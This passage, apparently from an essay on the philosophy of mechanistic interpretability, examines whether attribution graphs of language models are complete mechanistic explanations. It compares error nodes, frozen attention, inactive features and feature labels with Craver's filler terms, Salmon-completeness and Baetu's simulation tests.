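Researchers know an error node's vector exactly and can calculate how much it adds to every feature in the graph, but they cannot describe its role in words. By contrast, saying that a brain region "encodes" a memory names what the region does without giving any quantity.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between a component's causal relevance and its causal role. An intervention may show that a component affects a behaviour and still fit several accounts of what the component does. In their example, briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so its effect is poor evidence of what the region itself does.

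Removing an error node poses the same problem. The output may get worse because the node carried information the model needed, or because later components received an input unlike any they normally get. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component is supposed to perform and predict which quantities should change and which should not. This is easy for a feature labelled "say DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues did something close to it, but nobody has an operation to propose for an error node.

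The second premise of the argument is therefore slightly too strong. Researchers can tell which features an error node raises and lowers, and a node that strongly promotes "say DAG" evidently helps to produce "DAG". But they cannot tell what information the node contains or why the model computed it. This partial knowledge is enough to call the node a black box, since a black box does not need a name. It also confirms that "filler term" is the wrong label, because an error node lacks the part of the description that a filler term supplies.

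Knowing the value of each error node is useful in practice because an interpretability researcher can rank the error nodes in a graph by influence and start with the most influential. A neuroscientist has no way to look up which of several uses of "encode" leaves the most unexplained.

### The leakage current

Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for the action potential contains a term that resembles an error node more closely than "encode" or "channel" does. The total current across the membrane is

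$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l).$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the next two are the potassium and sodium currents. $V$ is the voltage relative to rest. Each current is zero when $V$ equals the constant in its bracket. The $G$s are maximum conductances, and $n$, $m$ and $h$ vary with voltage and time. The last term is the leakage current, which Craver describes as "a sum of smaller currents for other ions".

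Like an error node, the leakage current lumps together whatever the other terms leave out. If a physiologist added a separate term for one of the other ions, the leakage current would shrink, just as a residual shrinks when a transcoder gains a useful feature. The leakage current can also compensate for mistakes in the other terms. When the cell is at rest with no applied current, $I$ and $dV/dt$ are both zero, so the leakage current has to cancel the sodium and potassium currents exactly. If someone had overestimated the potassium current at rest, the leakage term would have to make up the difference. Physiologists can still use this term without thinking that it stands for one kind of ion, which considerably weakens the objection that an error node stands for no single part.

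The leakage current differs from an error node in how it responds. If the voltage rises by 10 millivolts, the leakage current rises by $10\,G_l$. The term can be rewritten as $G_l V - G_l V_l$, a part that varies with the voltage and a part that does not. An error node is like a leakage current that someone measured at one voltage and then held at that value. A closer counterpart would be

$$e(x) \approx e(x_0) + J_e (x - x_0),$$

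where the matrix $J_e$ describes how the residual responds to small changes in the MLP's input. The error node keeps only $e(x_0)$. Adding the second term would give it incoming edges and let it respond to interventions, though only approximately, and at the cost of a graph with many more edges.

| | "Encode" | Leakage current | Error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Named | Named: current carried by other ions | Not named |
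| Value | Not given | Given at every voltage | Given on one prompt |
| Response to earlier changes | Left open | Included | Wrongly fixed at zero |
| What it stands for | Left open | Several ions | A mixture, partly the copy's own mistakes |

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for membrane permeability give the sodium and potassium conductances for any change in voltage over time. Everyone knew what role the conductances played, but a "filler-process", as Craver calls it, stood in for how the membrane changed them. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, says lookup tables could have described the conductances just as well. An error node is like a single entry in such a table, without a label for what the table describes.

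The identification therefore holds only in a weaker form than the third line of the argument suggests. If the graph describes the original model, an error node is a black box that has outputs but no inputs, and its contents are fixed at one prompt. It is not a filler term, and researchers should not expect to discover the part it stands for in the way that biochemists isolated the sodium channel. The argument's conclusion still holds, because a description with any relevant gap is a sketch, whether or not the gap is a standard black box. An attribution graph is therefore a mechanism sketch if its error nodes supply a relevant part of the computation.

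## Gaps that no error node marks

If transcoders reproduced every MLP output exactly, every error node would hold a vector of zeros, and both graph scores would be perfect before pruning. The graph could still be incomplete, because the scores only measure how much influence starts at error nodes, not what the method leaves out in other ways.

### Frozen attention

An attention layer has several heads, each of which separately moves information between positions. For each token, a head scores that token and all earlier ones, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. Attribution graphs take these weights from the original model's run and treat them as fixed. They show what information the heads moved, but not why the heads took it from one token rather than another.

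Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". For example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about enjoying visits to an Aunt Sally, followed by the unfinished sentence "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and Haiku continued with "Sally". In the graph, edges run directly from features for "Sally" to the output. This shows that Haiku wrote "Sally" because the word occurs earlier in the prompt, but doesn't explain why Haiku repeated this word instead of another.

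Researchers already knew roughly what the answer was from small attention-only models. These models have induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is "a kind of regression" here, because older methods could find this mechanism.

In a second example, the prompt to Haiku was "In what year did World War II end?", with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the letter itself. It omits how Haiku picked 1945, which is the only interesting part of the task.

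These omissions don't lower either score. An edge from the token "Sally" to the output carries influence from the prompt without passing through an error node, so it raises both scores. If all the influence ran along this edge, both would equal 1. The usual intervention tests don't reveal the omissions either, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed in those tests.

### Progress on attention

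Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Leaving normalization and adjustments for word position aside, a head's score for a pair of tokens is

$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that receives information, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token that supplies it, and $W$ is a matrix of the head's weights. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to write each $x$ as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives a list of products, each with one component from either token, and the largest products indicate why the score was high. They also recorded how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

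On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the scores of 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. On the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads favour tokens on which "correct answer" features are active. Weakening these features on option B and strengthening them on another option changed Haiku's answer.

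In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive their main input from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carry that input. One group of heads is active when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't, and changing the colour features in the heads' scores was enough to turn a "Yes" into a "No". The older graphs could be misleading here because they add all heads together into a single edge, so a reader would see much the same inputs leading to opposite answers.

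These results close much of the gap, but not all of it. A token's weight depends on how its score compares with those of all the others, so a complete explanation would also cover why the head gave the others less weight. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects by inspection, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also could not determine how the model computes its "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscure the inputs that come from other tokens.

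Errors also enter the attention scores. Suppose a head's score were the product of two numbers, one read from each of two tokens, and features supplied 80% of each number. Products of two features would then account for $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the score, and the other 36% would involve an error from at least one token. Explaining a score as fully as either token therefore requires better reconstructions.

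Kamath and colleagues also had to give up the linear paths that transcoders provide through the MLPs. They tried methods that would have kept transcoders, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but the resulting edges through the MLPs may hold only for the exact prompt.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead trains sparse replacements for the attention layers, called Lorsa. It replaces both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model and recovers an induction circuit. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs of this type for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs have separate attention nodes, each with a list of the feature pairs that direct attention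 from one position to another.

Freezing attention is still common, however. Hanna and Ameisen froze it in their 2026 study of planning, and they note that their edge weights omit any effect a feature has on attention patterns. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method that divides attention scores among features and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained. This remainder is a close counterpart to an error node, and freezing attention patterns provides no similar measure.

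### Features that matter by being inactive

Attribution graphs include only active features, but a feature can affect the output by being off. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, reports that Haiku has "can't answer" features. Features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress them. They are active for a question about the invented "Michael Batkin" but inactive for one about Michael Jordan, so the graph for the Jordan question omits them.

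Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of $+3$ from features for the question and $-5$ from features for a familiar name. Its total input is $-2$, so it stays inactive, and the graph has no node for it and shows neither input. The graph may trace the answer "basketball" back to "Jordan" and "sport", but it doesn't show why Haiku answered at all. This matters most when a model makes something up, because researchers then need to know why the features that would normally stop it were inactive.

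An attribution graph leaves out inactive features. These features add nothing to the reconstruction, so omitting them causes no error, and a better transcoder would not fill the gap. The completeness score averages over the nodes in the graph, so absent nodes don't count toward it.

Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and examining the features that either prompt activated. This works well when someone has thought of the right comparison, but the replacement model for Haiku has up to 30 million features, almost all of them inactive on any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

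Looking at the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, and most of these connections probably have no effect on the model. The natural filter keeps only pairs of features that are often active together, but it also removes the connections that explain how one feature reliably suppresses another, since those two features are seldom or never active together.

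### Labels as filler terms

Error nodes have no descriptive labels, so they are not filler terms in Craver's strict sense. Features do have labels, and some of these labels are such terms. For example, features that promote a particular word are commonly labeled "say X". This label describes well enough the feature's effect on the output, which researchers can read from the weights. But explaining the word "during" by the activity of a "say during" feature only names the role of producing the word, without describing the conditions under which the model produces it.

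The label may not correspond to a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specialized features. The features presumably respond to different contexts that call for "during", but the label omits those contexts, so it doesn't show how the features differ.

"Correct answer" is a more serious case. It explains where attention goes better than the older graph did, and the steering experiments support that explanation. But it explains almost nothing about how Haiku knows when the war ended, because detecting the correct answer is the ability that needs explaining. Kamath and colleagues say they could not trace how the model computes these features, so by Craver's standard the term is harmless in their paper. It could easily become harmful if others repeat it without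 that caveat.

Some labels are also wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one arithmetic feature as detecting sums that end in 5, because such sums tended to follow it in ordinary text. When they checked it against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Only 100 of the pairs have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, whereas 1,000 have sums ending in 5.

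The mistaken label hides a step in the calculation. When a feature reads two numbers directly, its input $f$ is a sum of separate contributions from each, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

When each digit contributes separately to a feature's input, the inputs for $1+4$ and $2+3$ have the same total as the inputs for $1+3$ and $2+4$. If a feature is active on the first two, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active on $1+3$ or $2+4$. No feature can therefore detect a sum of 5 in one step. The calculation requires intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, which later features combine. Someone who accepted the wrong label would think the sum had appeared directly and would have no reason to look for the intermediate step.

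Labels can also make a coincidence look like an explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in $36+59$, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would have given.

Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, and labels for features connected with refusal or unfamiliar names are probably less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap between their labels and what the features represent as another major source of error. The graph scores don't measure this gap, so shuffling the labels among all the features in a graph would leave both scores unchanged.

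### The same output by a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might compute the MLP's output in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short and explicitly preliminary note, gives a simple example. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input as

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

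where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned these same two features for each number. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature just for $p$, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top}x - b).$$

The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, but the transcoder learned to because the sparsity penalty is lower when it reproduces $p$ with one feature than with three.

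Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and no other feature is active near $p$. On $p$, $p^{\top}x = 3$, so the feature contributes $(1, 1, 1)$ to the first three numbers, which matches the original layer exactly. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original layer gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$ but the copy gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. A graph for $p$ would contain one feature with an obvious meaning and no error, but it would describe a mechanism the original layer does not have.

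Cross-layer transcoders have more opportunity to misrepresent the model's computation, because one feature can replace steps that span several layers. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features that each write one vector of length 1 have a total of 4. Training may thus favour a single early feature even where the original model works in steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions. If they also occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism, but short paths tend to raise the replacement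 score.

Researchers seldom know the true parts of a real language model, so they usually can't tell directly whether a transcoder has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on children's stories so that only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, so these vectors are the true parts. A transcoder with the same number of features, also limited to eight at a time, reached a normalized error of only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

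Korznikov and colleagues present the transcoder's score of 0.709 as a success, with some justification, since a sparse autoencoder scored only 0.465. But 0.709 is low for a transcoder with an error of only 1%. However, the score is an average that counts rare neurons as much as common ones, and rare neurons hardly affect the error, so the transcoder may have scored much higher than 0.709 on the most heavily used neurons.

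*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the features active in later layers were near copies of single neurons. The paper also compared the Jacobians of MLPs and transcoders, which are matrices that give the change in each output for a small change in each input. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's was about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

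The residual's Jacobian is the MLP's Jacobian minus the transcoder's. If the MLP's and transcoder's Jacobians have cosine similarity $c$, the squared norm of their difference is at least $1 - c^2$ times that of the MLP's Jacobian. For $c = 0.3$, that is at least 91%. An error node that is small on the prompt can therefore belong to a residual that responds to input changes almost as strongly as the MLP does.

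However, the comparison covers every possible direction of change, including many that ordinary text never produces. Olah also argues that a transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads a feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian will contain traces of everything else those neurons represent, which researchers would rather leave out. This is a reason to expect a figure below 1, but it probably doesn't fully explain one as low as 0.3.

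Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the most active neurons in each MLP, corrected by a trained linear map. These models reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but their predictions were closer to the original model's. Evidently, some of what a transcoder captures reduces the reconstruction error without mattering to the model's behaviour. But attribution graphs from one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs from a similar number of neurons, and transcoders were better at isolating specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases.

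### Testing the copy against the original

Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely a copy's responses to interventions match the original's. In one of several tests of it, Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts, switched off each feature in the graph in turn, and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects. Because a Spearman correlation compares only rankings, this result does not show that the graph predicted the size of the effects. The test also ignored whether the effects were positive or negative.

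The correlation may also make the graph look somewhat more accurate than it is. The researchers point out that, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights. Only indirect effects, where a change in one feature alters a second and through it a third, seriously test the graph. A correlation that combines direct and indirect effects is therefore likely to be higher than one for indirect effects alone.

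Comparing the whole copy with the original is a more demanding test, and it gave a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a change. That similarity implies a normalized squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, close to the measured 0.4, so nearly all the mismatch at this point comes from the direction of the effects rather than their size. In later layers the sizes can become badly wrong too, especially with larger transcoders. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster.

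These results seem hard to reconcile with the successful interventions on the acronym and other prompts. Part of the explanation is that those interventions were much easier tests, since they changed whole groups of features and only the direction of the effects had to be as expected. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activity, because reducing them to zero did not change the output enough. Reducing them to zero should usually have been enough if the features in the graph were all that mattered, and the researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

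The original model can also compensate for an intervention. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that after researchers disable an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. Kamath and colleagues saw something similar on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Some of the compensation may come from components that were inactive on the original prompt and so absent from its graph. When an intervention on a feature has a weak effect, the feature may therefore be unimportant, or the model may have a substitute for it.

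### Which gaps mislead more

In Craver's terms, an error node marks a gap in the explanation, but frozen attention, missing inactive features, overconfident labels and unfaithful mechanisms leave gaps that are masked. Masked gaps are probably more likely to mislead readers. In the graph for the disguised request for a password-searching program, error nodes cover nearly all the disguised words, so a reader is unlikely to mistake the graph for an explanation of the refusal. The "Aunt Sally" graph explains about as little, but it is easier to mistake for an explanation because it has a clear path from the prompt to the output, with readable features along the way.

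An error node has a position and a size, so a reader can see where the explanation stops and judge how much depends on it. These gaps have no such marker. Frozen attention, for example, matters little in the acronym graph and a great deal in the "Aunt Sally" graph, but a reader can't see this in either graph. One could reply that the gaps are hardly masked, since Ameisen and colleagues discuss all of them at length and Craver's test for a harmless filler term requires only that people acknowledge it, which specialists do. But a reader can't tell from a general warning which graphs it affects.

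A gap marked by error nodes can damage an explanation more than an unmarked one. Error nodes ruined the graph for the disguised request, whereas the acronym graph is informative even though it leaves attention unexplained. The danger of an unmarked gap is that people will trust the explanation too much, and the graph scores can add to this. If researchers replace frozen attention with sparse features, those features will have errors of their own. The new error nodes will tend to lower the scores, so the new graph could score worse than the old one even if it explains more of the computation.

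## What a complete explanation must contain

An omission counts against an attribution graph only if the graph ought to contain what was left out. A graph does not need to include the voltages in the computer running the model, but if it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally", it omits what most readers want to know. Mechanists need a standard of completeness to distinguish such cases, and critics have accused them of lacking one.

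### More details and more relevant details

Critics say mechanists are committed to the thesis that "more details are better", meaning that adding a fact about a mechanism always improves the explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel first formulated the thesis in 2013, and Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and others repeated the charge. Scientists routinely leave things out of their explanations, often on purpose. If the thesis were true, each omission would make the explanation worse, and a list of every molecule in a nerve cell would explain the cell's firing better than a textbook does.

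Craver's treatment of Hodgkin and Huxley gave the critics some grounds. He called their model a sketch because it covered changes in the membrane's permeability but not the molecules behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he regards even a model with substantial information about structures and intermediate causes as deficient if it omits relevant detail. But Craver denies holding the thesis. He points to his 2006 paper, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, where he allows scientists to depart from the ideally complete description for practical reasons.

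This reply is not quite enough, because the critics object to the ideal itself. If scientists fall short of the ideal only because readers have limited time and memory, a reader without those limits should still prefer the longest description.

Craver's 2007 norm is narrower. As quoted in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025), it requires "all and only" the components, activities, properties and organization "relevant to the multifaceted phenomenon to be explained". "Only" excludes irrelevant detail, but much detail counts as relevant when the phenomenon is multifaceted. An action potential, for example, has a height, a duration and a speed, and almost any fact about a nerve cell makes a slight difference to at least one of them.

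Gases raise the same problem. Mechanists would say that the motion of a gas's molecules explains its behaviour better than the laws relating pressure, volume and temperature do. They don't usually ask for the exact forces between the molecules, although different forces would change the gas's behaviour a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a norm of completeness has to require an explanation to include the molecules' motion but not these exact forces. It can't do this if it counts a factor as relevant whenever the factor makes any difference to any aspect of the phenomenon.

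The minimum an explanation must contain is less disputed. Craver and David Kaplan hold that a constitutive explanation must convey some information about the mechanism, a principle they call "some details are necessary". An attribution graph meets this requirement as long as some of its features correspond to something in the original model.

### Completeness for a contrast

In 2020 Craver and Kaplan answered the charge by being more specific about what an explanation explains. They assess completeness relative to a contrast, such as why a cell fired rather than staying at rest, instead of relative to everything about the firing. Their standard is Salmon-completeness, after Wesley Salmon, a philosopher who held that explaining an event means locating it in the world's causal structure. The Salmon-complete mechanism for $P$ rather than $P'$ is the set

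$$R(P, P') = \{\text{all and only the factors relevant to } P \text{ rather than } P'\}.$$

Craver and Kaplan then replace "more details are better" with "more relevant details are better". A model that contains more of the details in $R(P, P')$ than another has more explanatory force for that contrast, other things being equal, while details outside the set add none.

Suppose someone halves a gas's volume and asks why the pressure roughly doubled rather than staying the same. The pressure doubled because molecules strike the walls about twice as often, and the forces between them hardly matter. If the question is why the pressure rose by a factor of 1.98 rather than exactly 2, those forces may be the whole answer. A description of the gas that omits them can be complete for the first question and badly incomplete for the second.

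The acronym graph works the same way. If someone asks why the model wrote "DAG" rather than "DAC", the path from "Group" is relevant, while those from "Digital" and "Analytics" probably promote both tokens about equally. If they ask why it wrote "DAG" rather than "TAG", the path from "Digital" matters most. So we have to pick a contrast before we can judge how complete the graph is by this standard.

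It is safer to compare models by inclusion than by number of details. One model is then more complete than another if it contains every relevant factor the other does and at least one more. Counting details can mislead because the count depends on how features are grouped. Ameisen and colleagues merged three features for "Digital" into one supernode, and listing them separately would turn one detail into three without helping to explain "DAG". Many pairs of models can't be ranked by inclusion. For example, a graph that explains attention and a graph with smaller MLP errors may each contain something relevant that the other lacks.

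The proviso "other things being equal" also matters, because a graph with more features can explain less if its labels are wrong. A model can fall short of Salmon-completeness and still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that otherwise nobody would ever have explained anything, and suggests judging models by which is more complete, which doesn't require knowing what a complete model would contain. It also mentions a worry, shared by some of its authors, that scientists already collect ever more microscopic and often irrelevant data in the name of mechanism, and that a norm of completeness could encourage this.

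### Contrasts as descriptions

In 2021, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accepted the use of contrasts but argued, for three reasons, that it fits badly with another of Craver's views, the "ontic" conception of explanation. On this conception, the mechanism in the world explains the phenomenon, and a diagram or text only conveys the explanation.

The first is the odd ontology problem. A nerve cell produces a pulse that peaks at 30 millivolts. Peaking at "30 millivolts rather than more" is not a further event in the cell, so it is hard to see how a mechanism could produce it. The second is the multiplication of mechanisms. If each contrast has its own set of relevant factors, and each set is a mechanism, a single pulse has one mechanism for peaking at 30 millivolts rather than 40, another for peaking at 30 rather than 20, and so on without end. The third is the ontic completeness problem. A mechanism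 always has all its own parts, and only a description of it can leave some out. If the mechanism itself is the explanation, a norm of completeness has nothing to apply to.

In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw summarize Kohár and Krickel's remedy, which is to treat contrasts and their explanations as representations. The cell then has one mechanism, which people can describe in many ways to answer different questions.

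An attribution graph is a representation, so people can ask if it is complete whether or not they favour the ontic approach to explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who favour that approach accept that scientists rely on representations to communicate their findings. The third problem therefore need not threaten mechanistic interpretability, even though Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as producing ontic explanations.

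### Why 30 millivolts and not more?

Kohár and Krickel also give a procedure for working out what a complete answer contains. Suppose the action potential of a certain type of neuron always peaks at 30 millivolts, and someone asks why it doesn't peak higher. Krickel and colleagues list four steps:

1. Find all the parts, activities and organization that make up this neuron's action potential.
2. Find the mechanisms that produce action potentials with a higher peak.
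3. Pick the one from step 2 that is most similar to the mechanism from step 1.
4. List the differences between these two that all the mechanisms in step 2 share.

For step 3, Kohár and Krickel measure similarity by counting the changes it takes to turn one mechanism into another, much as a spelling checker compares words. For example, "dogged" becomes "froggy" in four changes: insert an "f", replace the first "d" with an "r", replace the "e" with a "y", and delete the final "d".

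Step 4 excludes whatever is peculiar to one alternative. At the peak the voltage has momentarily stopped changing, so (ignoring other ions) the sodium and potassium currents cancel, which gives

$$V_{\text{peak}} = \frac{g_{Na}E_{Na} + g_K E_K}{g_{Na} + g_K}.$$

Here each $g$ is the membrane's conductance for an ion at that moment, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that ion's current would be zero. If $E_{Na}$ is 55 millivolts, $E_K$ is $-90$ millivolts, and the sodium conductance is 4.8 times the potassium conductance, the peak is 30 millivolts. Raising the ratio to 6, for instance with extra sodium channels, moves the peak to about 34 millivolts. Keeping the ratio at 4.8 and adding sodium outside the cell until $E_{Na}$ reaches 60 millivolts also moves the peak to about 34.

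Some cells with higher peaks have extra channels and others have extra sodium, so neither belongs in the answer. In all the alternatives, the two currents balance at a higher voltage. That answer is correct, but it adds little to the fact that the peak is higher. A narrower contrast gives a more useful answer. If the comparison is with a neighbouring cell that peaks at 34 millivolts, the reason may simply be that the neighbour has more sodium channels.

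The same happens with language models. The many ways of producing a token other than "DAG" have little in common except that another token scored higher. The question of why a model produced "DAG" rather than "DAC" has a definite answer, which researchers can look for by running similar prompts that end in "DAC". An incomplete answer to a narrow question may therefore tell the reader more than a complete answer to a broad one.

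The four steps leave open how far down an explanation should go, from cells to molecules to atoms. Kohár and Krickel would stop at "crucial points of intervention", where someone can produce the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues admit that where these points lie may depend on the tools people have. In a language model, every number is about equally easy to change, so the least effort presumably means the fewest or simplest changes. Replacing the Texas feature with a California one is a much simpler way to get "Sacramento" than adjusting thousands of neurons one at a time, which is a reason to stop at features.

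Step 1 tells researchers to find everything that makes up the mechanism, but anyone who had done this would already have a complete description and would only need to cut it down. Krickel and colleagues call the procedure a regulative ideal and say that real research is messier. The procedure works as a definition of completeness, but researchers with a partly understood system also need a way to tell whether they have missed anything.

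### Testing for missing parts

Baetu (2015) writes in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* that mechanists had said an explanation should include everything relevant, but had not said how anyone could demonstrate that it does.

Interventions alone can't show that an explanation is complete. If biologists block a protein and the cell stops responding, the protein matters. They can show this for ten proteins and still miss an eleventh. Intervention tests of attribution graphs have the same limit. Suppressing the "Digital" features shows that they contribute to "DAG", but it doesn't show what else does.

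Baetu instead proposes building a mathematical model that contains only the known parts, with the properties and organization specified in the explanation, and running it. If the simulation reproduces the phenomenon, the known parts are enough to produce it. He calls this a "parameter sufficiency" inference. If the simulation doesn't reproduce the phenomenon, the explanation probably omits something or contains an error.

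One of his cases is NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes involved in inflammation. In a resting cell, inhibitor proteins keep NF-κB out of the nucleus. When the cell receives certain signals of infection or injury, it destroys the inhibitors, and NF-κB enters the nucleus and switches on its target genes. One of these is the gene for IκBα, an inhibitor that carries NF-κB back out. Biologists had good evidence for every step, and together the steps seem to explain why NF-κB becomes active and then inactive.

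In 2002 Alexander Hoffmann and colleagues turned the steps into equations. With IκBα as the only inhibitor, the simulated activity of NF-κB kept oscillating for as long as the signal lasted. In ordinary cells the oscillations die down, so the steps, though real, didn't fully explain what the cells do. The difference came from two related inhibitors, IκBβ and IκBε, which cells make at a steadier rate. A model with all three inhibitors reproduced the damped response. Cells engineered to lack the extra two kept oscillating, much as the smaller model predicted.

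A reader could easily have missed this gap in a verbal explanation. "NF-κB activates its own inhibitor" accounts for a rise followed by a fall, but it doesn't establish whether the swings will continue. The missing parts were noticeable only from the numbers.

A successful simulation is limited evidence. Baetu claims that it shows a mechanism *capable* of producing the phenomenon, but the actual mechanism may be different. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations reproduced the action potential well, but the particles they tentatively proposed to explain them don't exist. A simulation is a much stronger test if experiments have fixed the reaction rates beforehand, since someone who can choose the rates freely may get the right curve from the wrong parts. A simulation may also fail because a rate is wrong, even if no part is missing.

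Some researchers build the proposed mechanism instead of simulating it. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler, whom Baetu cites, put three genes into bacteria. Each gene suppressed the next in a ring, and the bacteria's protein levels oscillated. Olah and colleagues did the same type of test when they built an artificial curve circuit for InceptionV1, and its success is evidence that their account left out nothing essential.

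### Replacement models as simulations

A replacement model without error terms is a simulation in Baetu's sense. Training has already fixed what each feature does, and researchers can run the replacement model to see whether its features alone produce the original model's output. For the 18-layer model, they produced the same most likely token as the original on only about half of a difficult set of prompts.

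A mismatch may come from missing features, wrong features, or small errors that accumulate over the layers. The NF-κB researchers were in a much better position because they had specific candidates for the missing parts and could test each in living cells.

The copy also keeps the original model's attention heads, which help it match the original's behavior whether or not anyone understands how they work. A perfect match would therefore show that the features can replace the MLPs, but it would leave attention unexplained.

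The test's strictness depends on the contrast. Comparing the most likely tokens tests whether the features explain why the model produced this token rather than any other. Suppose the original gives "an" a logit of 5.0, "a" 3.5 and every other token less, while the copy gives "an" 4.1, "a" 3.0 and "the" 4.3. The copy fails because its top token is "the". But it still ranks "an" above "a", so its features may be enough to explain that preference, though not its size, since the copy's lead is 1.1 and the original's is 1.5. A match rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the features are insufficient for half of all contrasts.

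Adding the error terms turns the test into a formality. To see why, suppose Hoffmann's team had measured the activity $n(t)$ of NF-κB at every minute, compared it with the simulated activity $\hat{n}(t)$, and added the difference to the simulation:

$$\hat{n}(t) + [n(t) - \hat{n}(t)] = n(t).$$

With a filler term, the simulated curves would have matched the data perfectly even without IκBβ and IκBε, with every reaction rate wrong, or with no proteins in the simulation at all. Error terms likewise make a replacement model match the original model on one prompt regardless of which features it contains, so the match is no evidence that the features are complete.

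The two inhibitors also corrected the simulation, but unlike the error terms, they count as an explanation. Biologists could identify them independently of the mismatch they were supposed to repair, and the enlarged model made correct predictions about cells that lacked the inhibitors. A stored error vector is the mismatch itself and gives no prediction for the next prompt.

### Three meanings of "completeness"

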